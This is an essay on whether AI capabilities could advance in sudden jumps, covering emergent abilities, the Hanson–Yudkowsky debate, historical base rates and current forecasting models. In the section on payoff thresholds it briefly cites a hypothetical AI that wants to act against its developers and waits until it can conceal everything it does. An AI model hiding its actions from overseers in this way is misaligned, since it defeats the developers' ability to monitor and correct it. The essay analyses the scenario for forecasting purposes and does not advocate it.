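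The cause is hard to isolate, because developers also began to use more compute when running models and more reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress may have sped up less in other areas.

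### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Language models sometimes seem to gain an ability abruptly when they are made larger, without any new idea. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities *emergent*.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. In one large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent jumps appeared under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for sums with some correct digits, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size.

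Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, extend the argument. Let L be the model's error per token above the floor. The chance of producing the right token is then about e^(−L). If an answer has T tokens, all of them must be right, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is e^(−LT). For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Error per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
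|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

Each step multiplies compute by the same factor and halves the error, but the score stays near zero for the first two rows and then climbs quickly.

This can't be the whole explanation, at least in its simplest form. Fogelson and colleagues note that with Chinchilla's measured exponent, it takes about 90 times more compute to halve the error. Going from 1.8% to 37% requires halving the error twice, which would take 90², or 8,100, times more compute, while many of the reported jumps happened over a much smaller range. Error on a particular task may fall much faster than error on text in general. The explanation could then still hold, but the general trend would give little warning of a jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found tasks on which models did no better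 than chance until their general error fell below some threshold, even with scoring that gave partial credit.

Chance may account for some of the rest. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small models of each size, changing only their random starting values. On some tasks, some models succeeded and the others failed almost completely. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size, as most developers do with large models, could easily mistake this gradual rise in the probability of success for a sudden jump in ability.

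Even when a jump is an artefact of scoring, the strict score may be the one that matters. A program with one wrong line may not run, so its user gains little from a rise from 0.03% to 1.8%. A developer could still predict the improvement by tracking the error per token, but only on tasks that somebody had thought to test.

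## Whether one more insight could transform AI

The Transformer is simple to describe, and in Gundlach's experiments it accounts for most of the efficiency that language models gained up to 2023. Some researchers think that one more such idea would be enough to produce general intelligence, and that it would take effect much faster than the Transformer did. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on a blog they then shared, and again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. They and colleagues later published the exchanges as a book. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability within weeks or hours. Hanson also expected rapid change eventually, but spread over many systems and companies.

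According to Overcoming Bias, the audience at their 2011 debate favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before it and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Both men lost supporters. Hanson counts the result as a win but says it probably proves little.

The argument for a decisive insight needs three premises:

1. General intelligence has a simple core, which somebody could find in one step or a few.
2. Present AI systems lack this core, or part of it.
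3. Once somebody finds it, it will work quickly and on the computers people already have.

All three have to be true. Someone who thinks each is 60% likely, given the ones before it, should put the conclusion at 0.6³, or about 22%.

### Apes, genomes and the cortex

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a simple core is that humans evolved so recently. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees some six or seven million years ago, which left evolution time for only modest changes to the brain. In a debate with Christiano about what follows from this (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution selected our ancestors for chipping stone axes and outwitting other apes, yet the resulting brain could also build nuclear reactors. He concludes that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must open up a very wide range of abilities.

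AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and that humans may not be so far ahead of earlier hominids by that standard. If evolution had selected for human-like achievements all along, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains might have done the same things somewhat worse. Yudkowsky answers that small changes with enormous effects are possible regardless, since evolution produced one while selecting for something else.

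Hanson attributes the difference between humans and chimpanzees to culture. Language let humans pass on what they had learned much more precisely than chimpanzees can, and free hands gave them more ways to use it. He thinks culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, after which it accumulates. In this account, too, a small change had a large effect, but it changed how well people shared ideas, not how they thought. If Hanson is right, language models may already have much of what separates humans from chimpanzees, since they learn from humans' accumulated text.

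The size of the genome is another argument for simplicity. Human DNA has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome fits in about 750 megabytes. *Secret sauce for intelligence* lists this as an upper bound on how much information must be built into an intelligent system before it starts learning. The real figure should be much lower, because only part of the genome concerns the brain.

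But 750 megabytes would hold about 1,500 long books, whereas the code for a basic Transformer fits on a few pages. The brain's design could be tiny compared with its trillions of connections and still contain thousands of separate tricks. A short program can also be very hard to find, because there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, programs only 100 bits long.

Steven Byrnes, who did physics research before turning to AI safety in 2021 (Doom Debates, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*), has a better argument for a simple core. His *Foom & Doom 1* describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as roughly 100 million copies of one unit, each with about six layers of cells. The same arrangement handles vision, language and movement, which suggests one general learning method rather than a separate program for each skill. Experiments on ferrets offer some support for this. When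 Mriganka Sur's laboratory rerouted signals from the animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part came to respond to visual patterns.

However, AI might already have an equivalent of a uniform cortex. One reader of Byrnes's essay replied that the cortex seems to do roughly what a Transformer does, building a model that predicts what comes next. On this view, language models are more likely to be missing something from the older parts of the brain beneath the cortex. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how the cortex works, and points out that dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another.

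### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. It was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, since the program did better without any of the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries.

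Hanson answered that one large gain should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large gains happen, just as one large earthquake doesn't change the estimated frequency of earthquakes. He said two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence. He also thinks Go is too narrow to be informative. A small team can transform one product with a single innovation, but a general AI would need abilities as varied as those of a whole economy. If one of an economy's thousand equal industries doubles its output, total output rises by 0.1%.

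Christiano thinks the jump in Go performance, which was worth only a few years of progress, came from increased spending. Individual programmers had written most of the best Go programs before DeepMind, a large laboratory, began working on the problem. AI Impacts looked at the related claim that DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, was a discontinuity because it could learn several games. It had not investigated whether anybody had previously put much effort into that goal, but said that if many people had, it would expect more discontinuities in AI.

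Later systems give mixed support to the idea that AI can do without human knowledge. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II began by imitating human players. OpenAI's program for Dota 2 learned by playing itself, though its developers designed detailed rewards to guide it. Language models are much more general than any of these, and they start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

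### How fast a new idea would work

Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, researchers would need no more than about 30 person-years to make it far better than humans at almost everything. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. He also expects the new kind of AI to need a thousand times less training compute than the language models of 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest of that year, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A good consumer graphics card does about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it could do a thousandth of PaLM's training in about 290 days.

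He again uses the brain as evidence. Published estimates of its computing power mostly lie between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain performs between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations by age 30. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which is within this range. If the brain's computing power is near the middle of the estimates, lack of compute doesn't explain why GPT-3 was so much less capable than an adult. But this comparison leaves out evolution's role in shaping the brain, and Byrnes's own estimate is below the range.

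One objection to *Foom & Doom 1* is that a simple core need not lead to quick results. The history of the Transformer supports this objection. Its inventors published a short description in 2017, and its advantage was clear at once, but reaching GPT-3 took three more years and a great deal of money. Byrnes would say that the Transformer isn't the core he has in mind, and that developers have needed so much compute and effort because they are compensating for not having that core.

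Software is also easy to copy, so a company with one human-level AI could soon run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts does not think this would cause a jump by itself. A better audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each it replaces a player that was nearly as good. Copying makes a jump larger if the new system is already far better than the old one.

### Hanson's argument from small gains

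Hanson argues that most of the value in innovation generally comes from many small improvements. He says AI shows no sign of being different, so nobody should expect one insight to dominate. He thinks a single insight is especially unlikely to be enough for intelligence, because intelligence covers almost every mental task.

He also cites evidence from AI itself. Older researchers told him that proposed new designs were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, the program whose design Yudkowsky most admired, and concluded that AI's main problem was a lack of knowledge. Most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation.

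"Most value comes from small innovations" is harder to establish than it sounds. Hanson said in the 2008 debate that insights probably follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. If they follow it exactly, the largest fraction p of them supplies a share of the total equal to

p^(1 − 1/α)

where α is greater than 1, and a higher α means a more even distribution. If α is 2, the top 1% of insights supply 10% of the value. If α is 1.2, they supply 46%. So a power law is compatible with his conclusion and with nearly the opposite one, and someone would have to measure α for AI.

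The board game Arimaa, whose inventor designed it to be hard for computers, provides a small piece of evidence. A program beat the leading human players in 2015, and its developer published how much each recent change had helped. Changes over the preceding year added about 400 points to the program's rating. Two of them added about 80 points each, a few added between 25 and 35, and the rest added little. The two largest therefore supplied about 40% of the gain, but neither would have been enough alone.

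Gundlach's results for language models are less favourable to Hanson's view, because the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain in training efficiency. But the results cover only efficiency, not the growth in computing budgets that Hanson had stressed.

### What citations can show

In 2018 Hanson proposed testing whether AI research is unusually concentrated in a few large advances by checking whether its citations are unusually concentrated in a few papers. He pointed to a finding that citations are distributed among papers in the same way in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 then counts the same as one with 15 in a field that averages 3.

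Citations are spread quite unequally across papers. Under the distribution that Filippo Radicchi and colleagues reported in 2008, the most-cited 1% of papers get about 12% of the citations. But Hanson had no separate figures for recent machine learning and said only that he expected it to look like other fields.

He also noticed a serious flaw. Researchers may cite a paper according to its rank in the field, regardless of how much better it is than the next one. Suppose the four advances in one field improve performance by 100, 1, 0.9 and 0.8 units, and those in another by 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the best paper always gets half the citations, the two fields will look equally concentrated. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence of it.

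Citation counts can also exaggerate how much progress is concentrated in a few papers. Papers that already have many citations tend to attract more, so two equally useful papers can end up with very different counts because one became famous first. Citations also miss advances that companies keep secret. OpenAI released o1 without publishing its training method, so other researchers had no full description to cite. For these reasons, even complete citation data would be a poor measure of how much each advance contributed to what AI can do. The experiments that remove one part of a model and retrain it are a better guide.

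### A small last piece

An AI might lack something much smaller than a great insight. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes the computer engineer Wei Dai, who argues that John von Neumann's brain must have had almost the same design as an ordinary professor's, so perhaps a few adjustments could make an AI as superior to its rivals as von Neumann was to his colleagues. But geneticists have since found that differences in measured intelligence involve thousands of genetic variants, each with a very small effect, so von Neumann may have differed from his colleagues in many small ways.

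A related argument applies whatever the last piece is. Usefulness can have a *payoff threshold*, a level of performance at which a small further improvement suddenly becomes very valuable. For example, a steadily improving boat is no help in reaching the next island until it can last the whole trip. Yudkowsky gives the more worrying example of an AI that wants to act against its developers. It has good reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, but it may act once it can hide everything, so a small improvement in concealment can lead to a large change in behaviour.

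AI Impacts replies that people work harder to reach a threshold when crossing it is worth more. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second, and existing guns reach only 100. Manufacturers could charge a hundred times more for the faster gun, so they would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times more to make it. Bullet speed might jump, but the first fast guns would be so expensive that buyers would gain little. The benefit would grow gradually as the guns became cheaper.

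This reply assumes that people know where the threshold is and can profit from crossing it. Neither was true of nuclear energy in the mid-1930s. AI Impacts itself calls the argument theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

Christiano's view that heavy spending makes progress gradual rests on similar reasoning. Yudkowsky doubts it, and asked how, if so, Nvidia could charge ten times what its chips cost to make. Christiano guessed in 2021 that Nvidia's lead wouldn't last, but it did. This suggests that a company can stay ahead for years even when its rivals have a strong incentive to catch up. But Nvidia kept its lead through steady improvement, not one sudden jump.

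The threshold might also be human ability, so that a system slightly worse than people would be worth little but a slightly better one would be worth a fortune. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely because people differ widely in skill, and because an AI can overtake them on one task at a time while they continue to do the rest. Coding assistants have fit this view so far. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano considered Codex, OpenAI's early program for writing code, almost useless. He predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and the assistants did improve gradually over several years.

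### What would change AI Impacts' mind

AI Impacts says it would find the argument from a simple core compelling if two things were true. One is that there is strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, even compared with other innovations. The other is that "very simple innovations do tend to cause discontinuities", and that researchers have missed this because they haven't looked properly.

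When it wrote this in 2018, it had documented only about five discontinuities of more than ten years. Its later investigation found more, but most of these were ships, buildings and long-distance crossings, so they don't help meet the condition. Of the ten largest, only the atomic bomb owed much to a simple idea, and it also needed an enormous industrial project.

Some simple innovations from outside that list come closer. The fast Fourier transform cuts the work for 1,024 samples by a factor of about 205. If the cost of computing was halving every two years in the 1960s, that equals about 15 years of progress, enough to count as a discontinuity. Cooley estimated a 12,800-fold reduction for Janine Connes's planetary spectra, which equals about 27 years. But these figures compare the fast Fourier transform with the slowest method, and some programmers already knew partial shortcuts. The figures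 also apply to only one kind of calculation. Aluminium after 1886 is another plausible case.

Two or three good cases don't show that simple innovations tend to cause jumps. To test this, someone would have to list simple innovations without knowing their effects and then count how many caused a jump. Nobody seems to have done this, so the existing record doesn't meet AI Impacts' condition, though a proper search might.

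### How the 2008 debate looks now

In 2023 a reader reviewed the roughly 700 pages of the debate and scored the predictions that had become testable. Five had fairly clear answers.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, Lenat's hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or a computer copy of a human brain? | AI | Slightly more likely the copy | Yudkowsky |
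| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one system carry over to others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |

The reader put Hanson slightly ahead, mainly because of computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The score for sharing is more doubtful because, as some commenters pointed out, developers usually train each new model from scratch.

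The two sides disagree most about the Transformer. Yudkowsky lists it among his examples of sudden progress, and says systems like GPT-3 turned out simpler and more general than even he had expected. But the reader searched the debate for an earlier prediction that simple designs would generalise widely, and found no clear one. Yudkowsky had said about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated AI from human level, which isn't quite the same claim.

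The reader thought that improving AI in practice looked more like Hanson's picture, and cited Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes. A commenter disagreed, calling the Transformer's key idea very simple. He or she bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new insights. Meta came close in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version was an almost standard Transformer. However, the commenter had expected the new system to be as efficient as GPT-4, and Meta used more training compute than outsiders estimate GPT-4 required.

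Gundlach measured a much smaller advantage for the Transformer over the LSTM at low compute. This is evidence against another commenter's suggestion that researchers in 2008 would have got quite far with the computers of the time if someone had sent them the Transformer paper. The Transformer therefore seems to support Yudkowsky on how much of the algorithmic progress one simple idea can supply, and Hanson on how that progress arrives, because Google published the idea, every major developer adopted it, and the benefits came over years as budgets grew.

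### What present systems might lack

Byrnes doesn't expect language models to ever found and run a large company without human help, whatever developers add to them. He expects a different kind of AI, more like the brain, probably within 5 to 25 years. He doesn't defend his view of language models in the essay, and says we should find out fairly soon whether he is right.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, holds a milder version of this view. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. For example, a teenager can learn to drive with about ten hours of practice. Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI without new research. He suggested that one missing ingredient might be something like human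 emotion, which tells people early on whether they are on the right track.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta around the end of 2025 to start his own company, thinks language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world. He wants to train systems on video to predict what will happen in a scene, but not every detail. Yet he said in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive gradually, not as a single event after somebody discovers its secret. Someone can therefore accept that AI lacks something important and still reject the argument for a jump in capabilities.

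In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google similarly compares AI to the steam engine before physicists understood heat, and says that things we don't yet know about the brain would be very helpful to AI models. Engineers kept improving steam engines without that theory, for example in the mines of Cornwall. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano, however, argues that AI will probably keep succeeding even as it moves further away from neuroscience, according to The Transmitter (2025).

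Researchers have developed several alternatives to the Transformer, such as Mamba and an updated LSTM called xLSTM, that perform about as well in many tests but not clearly better. One of Byrnes's critics concludes that the design no longer matters much and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that the designs may share a limit because they all belong to the same general approach. The results fit both explanations, since the designs all learn from the same kind of data in much the same way.

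Others think present methods are enough. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", although he has also bet that a much better design than the Transformer exists. The two statements are consistent if the better design would only speed up progress.

In the most common version of this view today, AI will do the remaining research itself. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls this almost the default story of AI progress. In this story, each model is better than the last at building its successor, so general superintelligence follows soon after companies automate AI research. AI Impacts objects that such feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. It would take this one more seriously if measurements showed that it was unusually strong.

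If AI takes over the research, it might also find whatever insight is missing, and the two views would then predict much the same thing. Byrnes doubts that language models will find it, and expects them to help only the way search engines and software libraries already help researchers. But he also says he might not care if they made the discovery on their own, because he is worried about the AI that comes afterwards.

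## How the historical record enters a forecast of AI progress

Byrnes reasons from a theory of intelligence. Forecasters without one usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a class of similar cases (the reference class).

### From a frequency to a probability

Sempere's review of 50 technologies suggested that about four had a large, clear jump. If each technology has a history of about 100 years, that is four jumps in 5,000 technology-years, or a 0.08% chance of a jump per technology per year. If that chance is the same every year, the chance that a given technology has at least one jump in ten years is 1 − 0.9992¹⁰, or about 0.8%.

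Other assumptions that are about as easy to defend give very different answers.

| Assumptions | Yearly chance at the start | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 jumps, histories of 100 years | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 4 jumps, histories of 40 years | 0.2% | 2% |
| 12 jumps (all those Sempere called big), 100 years | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 12 jumps, 40 years | 0.6% | 6% |
| 4 jumps, 100 years, research effort doubles every two years | 0.08% | 7% |
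| 4 jumps, 100 years, research effort doubles every year | 0.08% | 69% |

The last two rows assume that the chance of a jump depends on the amount of research, not the number of years, and that AI starts with as much research per year as a typical technology. If effort doubles every two years, a decade contains as much research as 89 years at the starting level. If it doubles every year, the equivalent is nearly 1,500 years.

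*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. It is hard to imagine even twofold growth lasting ten years, since it would multiply the workforce by 1,024. The paper also cites evidence that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research. Doubling research effort may therefore leave the chance of a jump roughly unchanged.

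Sampling error matters less. Four cases out of 50 are compatible with a true share from 2% to 19%, which would put the ten-year chance between 0.2% and 1.9%.

Most of the disagreement is about whether AI belongs with the technologies that jump. Sempere estimates that a technology which jumps at some point has roughly a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. Multiplying this by the 8% of technologies that jump gives the same 0.08% a year as before, or about 0.8% over ten years. For someone who is certain that AI is one of them, the ten-year chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, which is twelve times higher based on the same historical data. Arguments that intelligence has a simple core affect the forecast by making it more likely that AI is one of these technologies. For AI, Sempere raised the 8% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, which gives about 5.5% over ten years, but he admitted that he had no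 principled way of doing this.

A narrower reference class, such as young technologies or software, leaves very little data. Sempere dated the first big jump for 11 technologies. Four of the jumps came within 50 years of his starting point (1750 at the earliest), three in the next 50 years, and four after that. These dates don't suggest that young technologies jump more often, though many of the 11 were already old in 1750. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for software. Even if somebody followed ten kinds of software for 40 years each and found no large jump, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.75% a year, or 7% over a decade.

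Measuring jumps in years is also a problem when progress is fast, because even a very large improvement can equal only a few years of progress. If the efficiency of AI training triples every year, a ten-year jump is a 59,049-fold improvement, and a hundred-year jump is a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷. One commenter on Sempere's estimate imagined a secret American project that spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate training compute was then growing, the project would have been slightly under four years ahead, short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. AI forecasters would want to know how often technologies jump by the equivalent of even two or three years.

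### Steady growth or random breakthroughs

According to Gundlach and colleagues, many forecasts assume that training efficiency improves along a smooth exponential curve, regardless of the amount of compute. Forecasts can instead treat progress as separate advances that arrive at random. The two approaches can give the same average but very different forecasts.

Suppose that efficiency triples each year on average, and that some capability needs a 59,049-fold gain. With smooth growth, it arrives in exactly ten years, because 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Suppose instead that all progress comes from breakthroughs worth 243-fold each (five years of average progress), which arrive at random, on average once every five years. The capability then needs two breakthroughs. The average wait is still ten years, but there is a 12% chance that both come within three years and a 9% chance that they take more than twenty.

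Randomness alone doesn't make much difference. If ten small advances arrive in an average year, each worth about 1.12-fold, the total gain after five years will be between 110-fold and 530-fold about two times in three. The spread depends on the size of each step:

spread = √(g × t × s)

where g is the average yearly growth, t is the number of years and s is the size of one advance, with growth and size both measured in natural logarithms. Steps that are 50 times larger on this scale make the spread about seven times wider.

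Gundlach and colleagues favour something closer to the breakthrough model. They describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. The Transformer was the only very large advance in their reconstruction of 2012 to 2023. If such advances occur at a constant average rate of one every 11 years, the chance of another within three years is 24%, almost the same as Alexander's one in four. But one event in 11 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every two years to one every four centuries. Forecasters can use the breakthrough model to see how wide the range of outcomes might be, but they have very little data to narrow it.

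### When an algorithm has to wait for compute

A sudden discovery doesn't necessarily produce a sudden capability. Cunningham and colleagues explain why in an appendix. Economists usually write an AI system's capability as

C = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Under this formula, an algorithm that is a hundred times better makes the system a hundred times more capable straight away. But if an advance pays off only at large scale, as the Transformer mostly did, the formula is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

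C = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only until A equals T. The table shows a hundredfold improvement in algorithms, followed by two tenfold increases in compute.

| | A | T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After the leap | 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Ten times more compute | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 1 million |
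| Another ten times more | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million |

In the last column, the leap has no effect at first. Each tenfold increase in compute then raises capability a hundredfold, until it reaches exactly the level the usual formula gives. Without the leap, the same compute would have produced a capability of only 1 million.

Forecasters could therefore be wrong in either direction. They may expect immediate results from a brilliant new algorithm and be disappointed, and if compute stops growing, they may never see those results. Or they may conclude from the disappointing start that the algorithm was unimportant, and then be surprised by how much it achieves after the next few increases in compute.

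The order can also be reversed. If A is 100 and T is already 10,000, a hundredfold leap in algorithms raises capability a hundredfold at once. A small theoretical advance would be most alarming in this situation. Companies may even be able to redirect some of their existing compute to exploit it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. A company that found a method that works only at large scale could in principle train a much bigger model without buying more chips, although it would have to give up many of its experiments.

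The formula is deliberately extreme, and the historical pattern behind it might not last. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If they ran short of compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that work in small training runs, as university researchers already do.

The same paper considers whether AI could accelerate its own development without any growth in staff or compute. For this to happen, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1. The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1. The second is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is roughly 6.5. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity,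 which therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

They estimate this last number roughly, from Anthropic staff's own judgement that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. They also think the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated. However, 9% is an average, and they believe the effect has been growing. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, well above the threshold.

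Even if AI progress accelerates, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. Overall efficiency almost doubles, then stops improving until somebody makes the other step cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

### How current forecasts handle breakthroughs

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a new forecasting model in December 2025. The model starts with METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and extends the trend to the point where AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how much automated coding, and later automated judgement about which experiments to run, would speed up research. The group runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

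The model allows for faster or slower progress, but not explicitly for a breakthrough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, asks in his comments on the model whether it should include a yearly chance that a new approach changes the slope of the trend. He suspects that current systems are seriously weak at learning continuously and at learning from little data, but he expects AI to help fix these weaknesses once it has accelerated research. The forecast already depends heavily on the shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model predicts full automation of coding in 2029 if the percentage growth rate of METR's measure keeps rising, and in 2034 if it stays constant.

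Epoch AI's *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) is an economic model in which spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", which is physical compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. More effective compute lets AI take over a larger share of tasks, which increases output and pays for more investment. In an optional setting, investors are unsure how much effective compute automation needs and learn from what happens, so the model can represent the discovery that automation is easier or harder than people thought. But it treats algorithmic progress as a single number, and the modellers acknowledge that this ignores how the value of an improvement varies with scale. The model therefore can't represent an advance that becomes useful only when enough compute is available. It also leaves out shortages of data.

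Official assessments mention breakthroughs but do less to quantify them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, says that progress by 2030 could "plateau near current capability levels, slow, remain steady, or accelerate dramatically", and attributes part of the uncertainty to "unpredictable technical breakthroughs" (quoted in Computer Weekly). The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) also treats stalling, slowing, continuing and accelerating progress as all plausible. Such a list is hard to prove wrong, but a government deciding whether to prepare for a plateau or an acceleration needs to know how likely each one is.

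In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other topics. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median specialist gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both estimates are far above the 0.8% base rate, but they concern a different event, since growth could triple without any single breakthrough if companies spend more or AI automates research. The sample of eighteen people is also small.

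### How well forecasters have done

Recent expert forecasts have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In an earlier study, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

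The programming result is less dramatic than it sounds, because 33% was five problems out of 15. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, for a total of three different ones. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's underlying success rate could easily be 15% or 55%. Still, the median expert had expected this score to take five years.

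The experts' errors are evidence that they misjudged the trend, not that they failed to foresee a jump. A forecast misjudges the trend if extending past results would have been more accurate, and misses a jump if results depart suddenly from that trend. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have improved at a roughly steady rate since the spring of 2024, so much of what surprised the experts may have been steady progress that was faster than they had realised. Forecasters who respond to such errors by assuming that breakthroughs are common would leave their estimate of the trend uncorrected.

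An earlier model by Tom Davidson is a clearer example of a trend error. With his own 2023 settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s when given the actual rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress. Correcting those inputs was enough to move the date by about a decade, without a breakthrough outside the model.

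The AI Futures Project has made errors in the opposite direction. Its new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than its model for *AI 2027* did. Part of the change reflects slower growth than the group had expected in the length of tasks AI can complete. But about two years came from correcting how the old model treated AI's contribution to research before coding is fully automated. The old model ignored that research tends to get harder, and it also had a bug. Such mistakes can change a forecast as much as a real breakthrough would.

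Nobody can yet check how accurate the longest-range forecasts are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that outperforms top professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The panel has underestimated several short-term results, so there is some reason to expect somewhat earlier dates, but a result on a benchmark of 15 programming problems is weak evidence about the whole economy.

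### Warning signs

A warning sign should change a forecast only if it appears more often before a jump than at other times. Suppose the chance of a jump in the next ten years is 2%, and a sign appears before 60% of jumps. If the sign also appears in 10% of decades without a jump, seeing it raises the chance to 11%. If it appears in 40% of those decades, the chance rises only to 3%. Nobody knows the false-alarm rate for most of the signs people suggest.

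The most promising sign is a new method whose error falls faster than its rivals' as training runs get larger, as the Transformer's did compared with the LSTM's. Researchers can measure this difference with modest equipment if they test a wide range of sizes. Such differences also seem uncommon. Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found little change in this rate between network designs or training methods, and one that found the Transformer ahead of the LSTM in speech as well. So a clear, repeated result should change a forecast noticeably. But trends in small models can be misleading, as they were for Kaplan's team, and a company may keep its result secret.

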